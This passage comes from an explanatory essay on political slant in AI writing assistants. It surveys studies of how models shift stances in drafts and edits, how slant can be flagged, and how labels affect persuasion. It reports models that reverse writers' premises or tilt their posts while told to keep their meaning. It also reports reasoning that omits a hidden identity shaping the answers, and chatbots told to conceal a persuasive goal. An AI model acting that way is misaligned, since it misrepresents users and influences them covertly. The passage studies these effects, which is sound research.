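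Whether losing a stance harms a writer's autonomy depends on what the writer meant to argue. The questionnaire before the task didn't ask for participants' views on money and happiness, so the experiment can't show how many neutral essays misrepresented their writers. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that they endorsed their essays, since they may not have realised that the assistant had affected their stance.

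A noncommittal draft is a clear loss of autonomy for a writer with an opinion, even if her beliefs don't change, because she set out to argue for something and published something else. An undecided writer may find the draft accurate, but it also spares her the work of reaching a view, and a main reason for the assistant to abstain was to leave that work to her.

### Edits that change the meaning

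When a writer brings a finished draft, abstaining means correcting the language and leaving her claims alone. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts, with the same comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

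The researchers compared meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The students' revisions made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction and often towards support for self-driving cars. One student had listed four objections before cautiously favouring the technology. GPT-5 mini reduced these objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation.

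The prompt for "minimal" edits partly explains the large changes, because it told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Asking for grammar corrections is a fairer test, and it produced much smaller changes. For Gemini and GPT-5 mini, those changes were roughly three times as large when the models also saw the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A writer who wants only her grammar corrected should probably leave such comments out.

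Even when changes are small on average, a single one can be serious, as with the grammar correction that reversed one student's premise. If the editor showed each correction separately, the writer could catch a deleted "not" before accepting the change.

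## The case for writing the text and flagging its slant

An editor that shows each correction separately already uses a simple form of flagging. If an assistant completes "The death penalty should" with "be abolished", it can add a small note that the ending takes a side.

The writer gets her sentence, which she wouldn't if the assistant abstained, and she doesn't have to read three alternative endings. She also learns about the slant, so she can discount the suggestion. Fisher and colleagues say this approach gives users full agency, since people who know about a bias can judge the text for themselves.

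Consent is the deeper reason for disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) draws on earlier arguments that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. A columnist who argues for abolition also tries to change minds, but her readers know this and can allow for it. The writer who told Bhat and colleagues that she was fine with her shift did not yet know about the assistant's slant, so her approval counted for less as consent.

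However, a writer who knowingly publishes a one-sided sentence has not agreed to change her own mind, and her views can still drift towards it. The strength of the consent argument therefore depends on how well people can resist an influence once they know about it.

### From a disclaimer to a marked phrase

Flags range from very general to very specific.

| Flag | Example | What the writer learns |
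|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI suggestions may be biased", under every document | Slant is possible |
| Published profile | A web page reporting that the assistant usually favours abolition | The usual direction of the slant |
| Label on one output | "This letter argues for abolition" | The stance of this text |
| Marked phrase | "be abolished" underlined, with a rival ending beside it | Which words take a side, and an alternative |
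| Change report | "Your draft supported the death penalty. This version opposes it." | The edit moved her stance |

Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" for the published profile. It would break down a system's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social ideology, and list likely sources of bias, with separate labels for different countries and languages.

Flagging slant is difficult because a model's measured leaning depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that models which looked left-leaning on a questionnaire sided mostly with centrist parties on Swiss ballot questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models one political test in 300 variations, and the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format shifted the results considerably. A profile based on a questionnaire may therefore be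 a poor guide to how the assistant will finish a letter.

Marking a phrase avoids this problem because the mark refers to the words on the screen. In the running example, the editor could underline "be abolished" and show a note in the margin: "This takes a side. Others would write 'remain legal for the worst murders'." If the suggestion continues "because it violates the Eighth Amendment", the editor should underline "violates", the contested part of the claim.

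*It makes you think* (2025) tested a similar design for drawing up shortlists. The software attached critiques and alternatives to its suggestions, and these prompted critical thinking among the 24 participants. The evidence was qualitative and the task wasn't political.

Flagging a phrase and noting a rival view in the margin is close to offering the writer a menu of two options. But the assistant's choice is already in the sentence, so a writer who ignores the note keeps it.

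When the assistant edits existing text, a suitable flag is a report of how the stance changed. Suppose a writer asks it to shorten "Some murderers deserve to die, but the state makes too many mistakes to be trusted with executions," and it returns "Some murderers deserve to die." On the 0-to-1 scale of support used earlier, the stance might have moved from 0.2 to 0.9 (invented numbers). The assistant could report the shift, show the clause it cut and offer a button to restore it.

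### How the software would detect a slant

The easiest way to flag slant is to have the model assess its own output. Fisher and colleagues warn that this could amplify a bias instead of exposing it, since the same model writes the text and judges it. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), models that assessed political articles they had written tended to prefer Democratic positions to Republican ones.

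A model's account of its reasoning can also leave out what shaped its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered political questions while impersonating a Democrat or a Republican. When researchers told the model to hide that identity, it never mentioned the identity in its reasoning, but its answers were still affected. An assistant with a hidden instruction to favour abolition could likewise explain its reasoning without mentioning the instruction. Asking for impartiality may not help much. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" usually made no difference to their bias towards whatever was associated with themselves.

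Using a separate stance classifier means the drafting model doesn't judge its own text, but the classifier can mistake other features of a text for its stance. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that the emotional tone of a text affected models' judgements of its position. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) reported that when a language model labelled news articles, it associated some topics with a party regardless of what the article argued. For example, it associated crime with Republicans. An angry letter about a murder could mislead a classifier in both ways if it ends by opposing the death penalty.

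The judge may also be biased. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had three language models score test passages from −100 (fully right-leaning) to 100 (fully left-leaning). On average, they gave the left-leaning passage 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. Suppose the judge's error adds 15.5 points to every score, and an editor flags any text that scores more than 20 points from zero. A left-leaning text would then be flagged if it leaned more than 4.5 points, but a right-leaning text only if it leaned more than 35.5.

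Subtracting 15.5 from every score would put the balanced passage at neutral, the right-leaning passage 77.8 points away and the left-leaning one only 34.6 points away. This correction works only if the right-leaning passage was that much more partisan.

The three judges agreed closely with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed this lean. *Poli-Bias* used a judge from a different developer than the models under test, checked it against a second judge, tested a version with the countries' names masked, and included a comparison with human ratings. Such checks need to cover each subject and language separately. When *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared three judges, their disagreements clustered in particular combinations of language and topic.

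Human judgement doesn't give a firm standard for which words are biased. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026), three experienced researchers marked biased words in short news statements. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three marked the same 119 words. Only two of them marked another 97, which the researchers then settled by discussion.

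Comparing a text before and after an edit avoids some of these problems. If the judge adds the same error, e, to both scores, it cancels out:

(s_after + e) − (s_before + e) = s_after − s_before

*Media Bias Detector* similarly treats differences between labels on the same event as more informative than single labels. But a judge's error may differ between the original and the edited text. If an edit only makes an angry letter polite, a judge that confuses tone with stance could report a change of position. A score for the whole text can also miss a single reversed sentence, which a sentence-by-sentence comparison would be more likely to catch. Autocomplete has no original to compare, so it has to rely on one of the other methods.

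### Whether labels weaken an influence

Much regulation requires a simpler label, which discloses only that AI is involved. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

Labeling a message as AI-generated does little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies. They told participants that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between labels, although 94.6 percent of those told that an AI wrote the message believed the label. Few people have firm views on the policies tested.

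Some earlier experiments did find that labeling messages as AI-written carried a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when researchers attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of a message don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. A more basic problem with using the label in drafting is that the writer already knows she is using AI.

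Disclosing what the AI is trying to do can have a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent AI label it rose by 13.1, which is unsurprising, since at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

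That disclosure revealed the stance, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, come closer to isolating the effect of naming a slant's direction. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves affordable housing, and had ChatGPT argue against it. A general warning that AI can be biased made no detectable difference. A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party cut persuasion by 23 percent, and a stronger version that added details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive cut it by 28 percent.

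Other results are less encouraging:

- Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had chatbots steer people towards certain books. When they warned people and labelled those books "Sponsored", the share choosing one fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a drop of about 12 points, but even that would leave the share far above the 20 percent expected by chance.
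- Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" lowered trust in the chatbot. It did not reliably reduce people's belief that they were in the right.
- Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss policy with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Only 54 percent of those given a slanted one noticed, and noticing made no detectable difference to its influence. People who said they knew more than most about AI moved less on some measures, but this was only a correlation.

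The experiments suggest that disclosing an argument's direction or purpose can weaken its influence, though it doesn't always. Where disclosure worked, people argued back more. They can do that with a chatbot but not with an autocomplete suggestion, which is a good reason to include the opposing view with the flag.

### Why a general warning differs from a marked phrase

Marking specific phrases can help a writer find the slanted sentences in a document, which a disclaimer can't do if it appears under every document regardless of slant.

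Suppose one in five suggested sentences is slanted, and the software flags 80 percent of the slanted sentences and 10 percent of the others (these numbers are invented). Out of 1,000 sentences, it would flag 160 slanted ones and 80 others, so two-thirds of the flagged sentences would be slanted. A standing disclaimer would apply to all 1,000 sentences, of which only one in five is slanted.

A general warning also leaves the writer with more to do than a marked phrase does. She has to remember the warning, find the slanted words, work out which way they lean and think of an alternative. A marked phrase with a rival ending shows her the slanted words and an alternative when she is deciding whether to accept the suggestion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) showed writers disclaimers before editing, and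 these failed. Because the two kinds of flag differ in this way, such failures of general warnings are weak evidence against marked phrases.

Direct evidence for marking phrases comes from a study of news reading. Hinterreiter had 214 Americans read short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one of six bias indicators or none. Participants then read new statements about abortion, without indicators, and clicked on the words they considered biased. People who had seen biased words highlighted found 37 percent of them, compared with 25 percent of those who had seen no indicator, and they wrongly marked proportionally fewer words as biased. A label showing the news outlet's political slant produced no reliable improvement. Each group had only about 30 people, and the study tested whether they could spot slanted words, not whether the words influenced them.

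People were also worse at spotting slant that matched their own politics. Missing the slant in "be abolished" does little harm to a writer who has always opposed executions. It matters more if earlier suggestions have moved a writer towards abolition, because she may stop noticing the slant as she comes to share it.

### Objections to flagging

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that even their stronger disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. This is likely in drafting, because nearly every sentence of a persuasive letter takes a side. If a writer asks for an abolitionist letter and gets twenty underlined sentences, she will soon ignore the underlining. The assistant could mark only stances she didn't ask for and edits that depart from her own stance. This would leave few marks in her letter and more in an undecided writer's, where they are most useful.

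Flags can also discredit one side. A judge that treats current law as neutral might mark "be abolished" and leave "remain legal" unmarked, so writers would see only abolition labeled partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results show how much this could matter. Warning people about ChatGPT's politics made them more resistant to correction, even though the researchers had instructed it to be truthful and to argue for the economists' consensus. With the stronger warning, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 percent to 22.1 percent.

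Readers may trust unflagged text more than they should. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones. A developer could test for uneven flagging with paired prompts, by checking whether the assistant flags equally one-sided sentences for and against the death penalty at the same rate.

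Flagging may also shift responsibility to the writer. Once a notice has appeared, the developer can claim that the writer knowingly accepted the slant, even if she was in a hurry or didn't understand the notice. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels which change how people see an AI without reducing its influence may offer a "false sense of protection", and they recommend improving the model's behaviour as well. The developer also controls what a disclosure contains, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

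The objection is strongest when the assistant could have avoided the problem. Any ending it writes for an undecided writer will take some stance, and a flag is a reasonable way to disclose that. But if the assistant can detect that a grammar correction has reversed a writer's conclusion, it should restore her wording instead of leaving her to find the flag.

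## Which stance assistants actually put into drafts

An assistant can restore a writer's wording, or mirror her view, only if it can write without adding its own stance. One way to test this is to request texts without naming a side. If an assistant receives the prompt "Write an essay about the ethics of the death penalty" a thousand times and most of the essays oppose executions, the assistant supplied that stance.

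### What assistants write by default

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench*, a test of this kind, from real user requests. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations and kept the political ones. From these they took 212 issues, such as "capitalism" and "the ethics of the death penalty", and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", leaving users' spelling mistakes in place. Each issue has a neutral version, a favourable one ("capitalism being good") and an unfavourable one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining all three versions of each issue with every template gives about 2.49 million prompts.

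To save computing power, the researchers used only 1,000 of the templates. They tested eight models in November 2024 and added Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025, so all ten models are now well out of date. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also classified every text into one of six categories: only favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly unfavourable, only unfavourable, or refusal. The researchers counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on the neutral version fell into the same category.

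All ten models had a default stance on at least 70 percent of the issues, and GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 (85 percent). These figures overstate how often the models took sides, because they count "neutral" as a stance. GPT-4o-mini was neutral by default on 69 of the 180 issues and took a side on the other 111. Few people would object to some of those sides, since 25 of the 212 issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. But even if all 25 are among the 111, GPT-4o-mini took a side that nobody had requested on the remaining 86, about two-fifths of the full list.

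The models appear to lean further against the death penalty than Democratic voters do. For 20 issues, the researchers compared the largest model from each of six families with American voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, so scores run from −1 to 1. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. A score of −0.5 could mean that 75 percent of the texts were against and 25 percent in favour, or that 55 percent were against, 5 percent in favour and 40 percent neutral. Either way, a supporter of the death penalty who asked for an essay without stating her view would usually not have received one that agreed with her.

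GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote neutrally about "the ethics of abortion", so the phrase "the ethics of" can't be the whole explanation for the moral objections. On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. But these issues are not a representative sample of American politics, and people who volunteer to answer questions on a website may not be typical voters.

The models took nearly identical stances on most issues, so switching assistants would have made little difference. The clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen and DeepSeek, both developed there, often wrote favourably about China's political system and almost never unfavourably, while the other models were more negative. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found that a model's country of origin also helped to predict its slant on US governance and foreign policy.

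### When the writer asks for one side

Models mostly wrote what they were told to. GPT-4o-mini did best, producing favourable texts on 78.7 percent of issues when asked for them and unfavourable texts on 92.9 percent. Much of the gap may come from issues that are crimes or hateful ideologies, since an assistant has good reason not to praise racism. The figures understate how often the model complied, because an issue counted only if a single category reached half of its texts. An issue with 45 percent "only favourable" and 45 percent "mostly favourable" texts would have counted as a failure.

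Hedging was much more common than defiance. On 36.3 percent of issues, GPT-4o-mini usually responded to a request for a favourable text by arguing that side but also mentioning drawbacks. For unfavourable texts, the figure was 40.6 percent. A hedged letter defending the death penalty, for example, might close with a sentence about wrongful convictions.

These numbers depend on how accurately Llama classified the texts. The lead researcher labelled 900 of them himself, and Llama mistook one side for the other in only five, so the direction of the default stances is fairly reliable. Llama was less accurate at telling "only" from "mostly", the distinction used to measure hedging. It labelled 207 texts "mostly favourable", compared with the researcher's 167, and 155 "mostly unfavourable", compared with his 170. The hedging rate is therefore probably somewhat too high for favourable texts and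 slightly too low for unfavourable ones.

Strong defaults were also harder to override. Across issues, the more often models wrote purely favourable texts on the neutral prompt, the less often they wrote purely unfavourable ones on request (r = −0.58). Mirroring therefore gives better help to writers who share the assistant's default than to their opponents, whose letters contain concessions.

The correlation doesn't prove that the default causes the hedging. Some positions have fewer good arguments than others, and a human ghostwriter would also find it hard to write a purely negative essay about helping the homeless.

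### Newer models and more natural requests

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. Chalmers University's finding that GPT wrote mostly neutral texts comes from this study. They took 107 policy proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax, from three popular online voter guides and combined them with 77 of the IssueBench templates. The six models were more recent and included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and a version of ChatGPT from May 2026.

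These models differed from one another more than the earlier ones did. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, while Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six models came closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but no model's distances to any two parties differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Eight parties give 28 pairs to compare for each model, so without the correction a few gaps would look significant by chance. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that no model's answers clearly favour one party and that the stance depends on the issue and the task.

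The language, the issues and the party system all changed along with the models, so this result does not prove that the slant of 2024 has faded. Any model that writes a mixture of favourable and unfavourable texts may also come out closest to a moderate party.

The templates may distort the results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templated prompts with real ones and with imitations of real ones written by Claude Opus 4.8. Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a person was to have typed them. For writing requests, they ranked the templated prompt first 26.7 percent of the time, the real one 35 percent and the imitation 38.3 percent. The templated prompts also made two widely used models look more slanted than the imitations did, especially when the request was meant to be neutral. The exaggeration went in the direction suggested by the words inserted into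 the template.

This criticism partly applies to the 2024 results. "Helping the homeless" was among the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently favourable, and the phrase already describes a good deed. But "the ethics of the death penalty" doesn't have that problem. The ranking experiment was also small, and templates did best on writing requests, the task researchers designed them for. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) avoids templates by taking its 200 prompts from Reddit posts, but it tests how models answer questions, not how they draft.

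### Drafts that sound surer than their writers

A writer who gives the assistant her opinion and her reasons provides far more information than a template does. Röttger and three colleagues ran five studies of what happens when writers do this. Two of the four were also IssueBench researchers.

In the first, during the summer of 2025, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals drawn from a list of 100. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, which wrote its own paragraph. The participants then edited that paragraph until it reflected their opinion and chose between the two versions.

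Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. They had already written their own, so they weren't choosing the AI's version to save effort. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers saw the paragraphs differently. They were a separate group of 10,017 people who didn't know who or what had written each paragraph, and each paragraph received about ten ratings. The researchers left out the 15.7 percent of cases in which the writer preferred her own version, since she would presumably not have sent the AI's. The table shows some of the average differences between the remaining AI paragraphs, including any edits, and those the same writers wrote themselves.

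| How the writer or text seemed | Change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Writers also seemed better educated and richer. The average change was nearly the same for all three models, and about twice as large when the model worked from a rating or bullet points as when it rewrote a full paragraph. Writers became harder to tell apart, because the AI changed weak paragraphs most. Those who had sounded least confident gained about 18 points of confidence, while those who had already sounded confident gained fewer than 3.

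When Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, they found that the AI's help had made the impressions less accurate. This weakens the argument that the writer's own words are a poor standard for judging the AI's paragraphs. A person who strongly opposes executions but writes badly may come across as lukewarm, and a clearer paragraph would correct that impression. Paragraphs that seemed clearer to readers did also tend to seem more extreme (r = 0.52), which leaves some room for this argument.

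Writers did not want to seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of this effect at 35 out of 100, compared with 80.8 for making their writing clearer. Yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme. Endorsement, one of the three parts of autonomy described at the start, is therefore weak protection here, because a writer can judge whether she agrees with each sentence but can't easily tell how a stranger will read the whole paragraph.

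### Warnings, instructions and a better choice of draft

In the second study, 499 of 669 new participants had to acknowledge a notice about AI's effects before editing and again before choosing a version. Some notices warned of unwelcome effects, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", while others named welcome effects or both kinds. None of the notices detectably changed how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. Each group had fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

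Röttger and colleagues infer that people don't accept these paragraphs out of ignorance, and may be trading some accuracy for clarity. The result is equally consistent with people accepting them because the notices, like other general warnings, didn't show writers which words to change.

The third study tested whether the drafts themselves could be fixed, using bullet points from 769 new writers. Without intervention, the AI's paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction that described the problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

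Choosing among several drafts worked better. The researchers first used the readers' ratings from the original study to train two scoring models. One predicts where readers will place a finished paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposal) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other looks at a writer's bullet points and predicts where readers would have placed the paragraph she would have written herself. The method then has four steps:

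1. The assistant writes ten candidate paragraphs from the bullet points, in two batches of five. It uses verbalized sampling to vary them.
2. The first scoring model gives each candidate k a predicted stance, sₖ. The second gives the writer's bullet points a target, t.
3. The software calculates how much more extreme each candidate is than the target, measuring both from the midpoint: δₖ = |sₖ − 50| − |t − 50|.
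4. It multiplies the size of δₖ by 0.688 if the candidate is too extreme and by 0.448 if it is too mild, then picks the candidate with the smallest result. The weights reflect the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of error.

Suppose a writer's notes mildly oppose the death penalty, and the target score is 30, which is 20 points below the midpoint of 50. A candidate that scores 22 is 8 points too extreme, so its penalty is 0.688 × 8 ≈ 5.5. Another that scores 40 is 10 points too mild, so its penalty is 0.448 × 10 ≈ 4.5. The software picks the milder candidate, although it is further from the target.

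With this method, writers seemed only 3.4 points more extreme than in their own paragraphs, a reduction of 54.6 percent. But they preferred the AI's version in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. The selected drafts also lost some of what writers liked, including more than a quarter of the gain in both clarity and confidence. Readers seem to form these impressions together, so a draft that sounds less extreme also tends to sound less sure and less clear. A company that wants people to use its assistant therefore has a commercial reason not to adopt the more faithful drafts.

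The formula compares distances from the midpoint and ignores which side a paragraph is on, which matters for contested questions. A candidate that scored 70, mildly supporting the death penalty, would also be 20 points from the midpoint and would receive a penalty of zero. Replacing step 3 with the difference between sₖ and t would fix this. The scoring models are also imprecise for individuals. Their average errors were 6 and 9 points, about as large as the exaggeration they were meant to remove, so the method improves drafts on average but can easily choose badly for one writer. The method also needs notes to work from, and someone who has typed only "The death penalty should" hasn't provided any.

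### How readers respond

The last two studies, in June 2026, tested whether the exaggeration affects readers. In one, 802 readers received 20 pence at a time and could give any part of it to the writer of a paragraph they had just read. Whatever they gave would be tripled, and they believed the writer could return some of it. They gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their own views before and after reading a paragraph, and the AI's paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did.

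Both effects were concentrated in the pairs where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. The extra persuasion in those pairs was 2.87 points, while the pairs with the least change showed no significant difference. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that the distortion produces the effects. But they sorted the pairs by the average change across 20 qualities, including clarity and informativeness, and the AI had changed weak paragraphs most. The pairs with the largest changes may therefore be those with the worst human paragraphs. The studies show that AI-assisted opinion writing persuades readers more, but they don't separate the effect of a stronger stance from that of better prose.

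### Edits that lean the same way

An average rise in extremity doesn't show whether an assistant favours one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested for this in the editing experiment that produced the earlier death penalty example. They gave nine models from five families short texts by people on both sides of 13 topics, and had the models turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts. LinkedIn offered a feature for improving posts for more than two years before dropping it. The models had hidden instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. Each model rewrote each text 15 times, using three differently worded requests.

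A set of classifiers scored every text before and after a model rewrote it, using the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, where 1 means in favour. One post, which ended with a feminist hashtag, complained that wanting a better world for everyone made the writer "ugly". Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it to say that being a vocal advocate for equality made her "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

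Models from different families mostly leaned in the same directions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved texts on feminism, abortion and climate change towards support, and texts on atheism towards opposition. The researchers excluded rewrites that switched sides, reasoning that nobody would post them. That assumption seems optimistic, since people in the British study left most drafts unedited. The exclusion also removed the clearest examples of the tilt.

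| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
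| School uniforms | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested, reversed fewer texts than Gemma, but on most of these topics it was still far more likely to reverse them in one direction than the other. On the death penalty, each of the nine models reversed more than a tenth of the supportive texts but no more than about 2 percent of the opposing ones. The models leaned the same way in the 2024 essays, where they had not been given a stance to preserve.

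An assistant's stated opinion poorly predicts how it edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model complete a statement of belief about each topic, and the correlation between that opinion and the editing tilt was 0.41. Opinions therefore account for about a sixth of the variation in the tilts (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism the relationship was reversed, and models that spoke well of it edited posts against it.

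One possible reason is tone. Many of the posts were sarcastic or hostile, and making a hostile post more engaging can remove its point. When a post claimed that Jesus "wasn't real", Gemma's improved version praised his continuing influence. If one side of a debate uses more mockery, an assistant that softens mockery will disadvantage that side even if it has no view on the subject. Tone would not explain the death penalty result as easily, since those texts were single-sentence arguments.

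The scores also need some caution. They measure how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, not how strongly the text supports something. The classifiers compare a text with the average of human-written examples from each side, and they may misclassify writing in a language model's polished style. They labelled 93 percent of the original death penalty texts correctly but only 82 percent of those on feminism, and no human raters checked the rewrites. Errors that fell equally on both sides couldn't produce figures as lopsided as 21.8 and 0.3 percent, but errors that fell mainly on one side could, so human ratings of the rewritten posts would be worth having.

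### A slant from a single guideline

The tilts in the editing experiment appeared despite the instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" feature and found a tilt that came from its instructions. The feature doesn't draft anything, but it runs on the same kind of instructions as a drafting assistant.

The researchers gave Grok 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate and collected 1,170 explanatory claims. Claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The difference was no longer statistically significant without the guideline that calls for "truthful and based insights" and invites Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one topic, and GPT-5.4 judged the claims, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

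A developer can apparently change the direction of a slant with a sentence, but can't remove it just by asking the model to preserve the writer's stance. That request achieved little in the British study, but unlike X's guideline, it didn't specify a direction in which to shift the draft. Tsirtsis and colleagues saw the same contrast when they added political viewpoints to Gemma's instructions. The more conservative the viewpoint, the weaker Gemma's tilt in favour of abortion became, until it reversed.

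### Hedging, exaggeration and tilt

The findings can look contradictory. The 2024 models softened one-sided texts, and heavy chatbot users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues more often ended up with neutral essays, but the British writers ended up sounding more extreme.

The results differ partly because the researchers compared the drafts with different things. IssueBench compares a draft with a request for one side, so a single sentence about drawbacks counts as hedging. The British study compared it with the writer's own text. If her paragraph was full of doubts, an AI version with one concession can count as hedged in IssueBench and exaggerated in the British study.

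The errors are also different in kind. Let a be the average change that an assistant makes to supporters' drafts on the 0-to-1 scale, and b the change it makes to opponents' drafts. Then

tilt = (a + b) / 2 and outward push = (a − b) / 2

A tilt moves everyone in the same direction. A positive outward push moves each side away from the middle, which is exaggeration, and a negative one moves each side toward it, which is hedging. The next table applies this to a death penalty supporter whose own draft scores 0.8 and an opponent whose own draft scores 0.2 (the numbers are invented).

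| What the assistant does | Supporter's new score | Opponent's new score | Tilt | Outward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Exaggerates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Tilts against the death penalty | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Exaggerates and tilts | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Readers' ratings of extremity would detect the assistant that exaggerates but miss the one that only tilts, because it makes supporters milder by as much as it makes opponents more extreme. The average shift that Tsirtsis and colleagues calculated, from equal numbers of texts on each side, would detect the tilt but miss hedging and exaggeration, because their effects on the two sides would cancel out. This also makes the study's confidence scores less of a worry. If polishing only makes every text clearer, scores on both sides should move outwards by similar amounts and leave the average unchanged.

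The remedies differ as well. Choosing the candidate whose extremity is closest to the writer's reduces exaggeration, but the current formula does not reduce tilt. Asking for a text that argues only one side might reduce hedging but increase exaggeration.

The tilt of the assistant in the last row would be the hardest for users to detect. The supporter would find her draft as strong as before, since the exaggeration and the tilt cancel out. The opponent would find his draft more forceful than he had intended and, judging by the British writers, would probably prefer it. Neither could discover the tilt without comparing the changes on both sides.

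## Whether biased suggestions change what writers believe

To test whether biased suggestions change what writers believe as well as what they write, researchers have mostly used autocomplete assistants set up to suggest text favoring one side.

### The first large experiment

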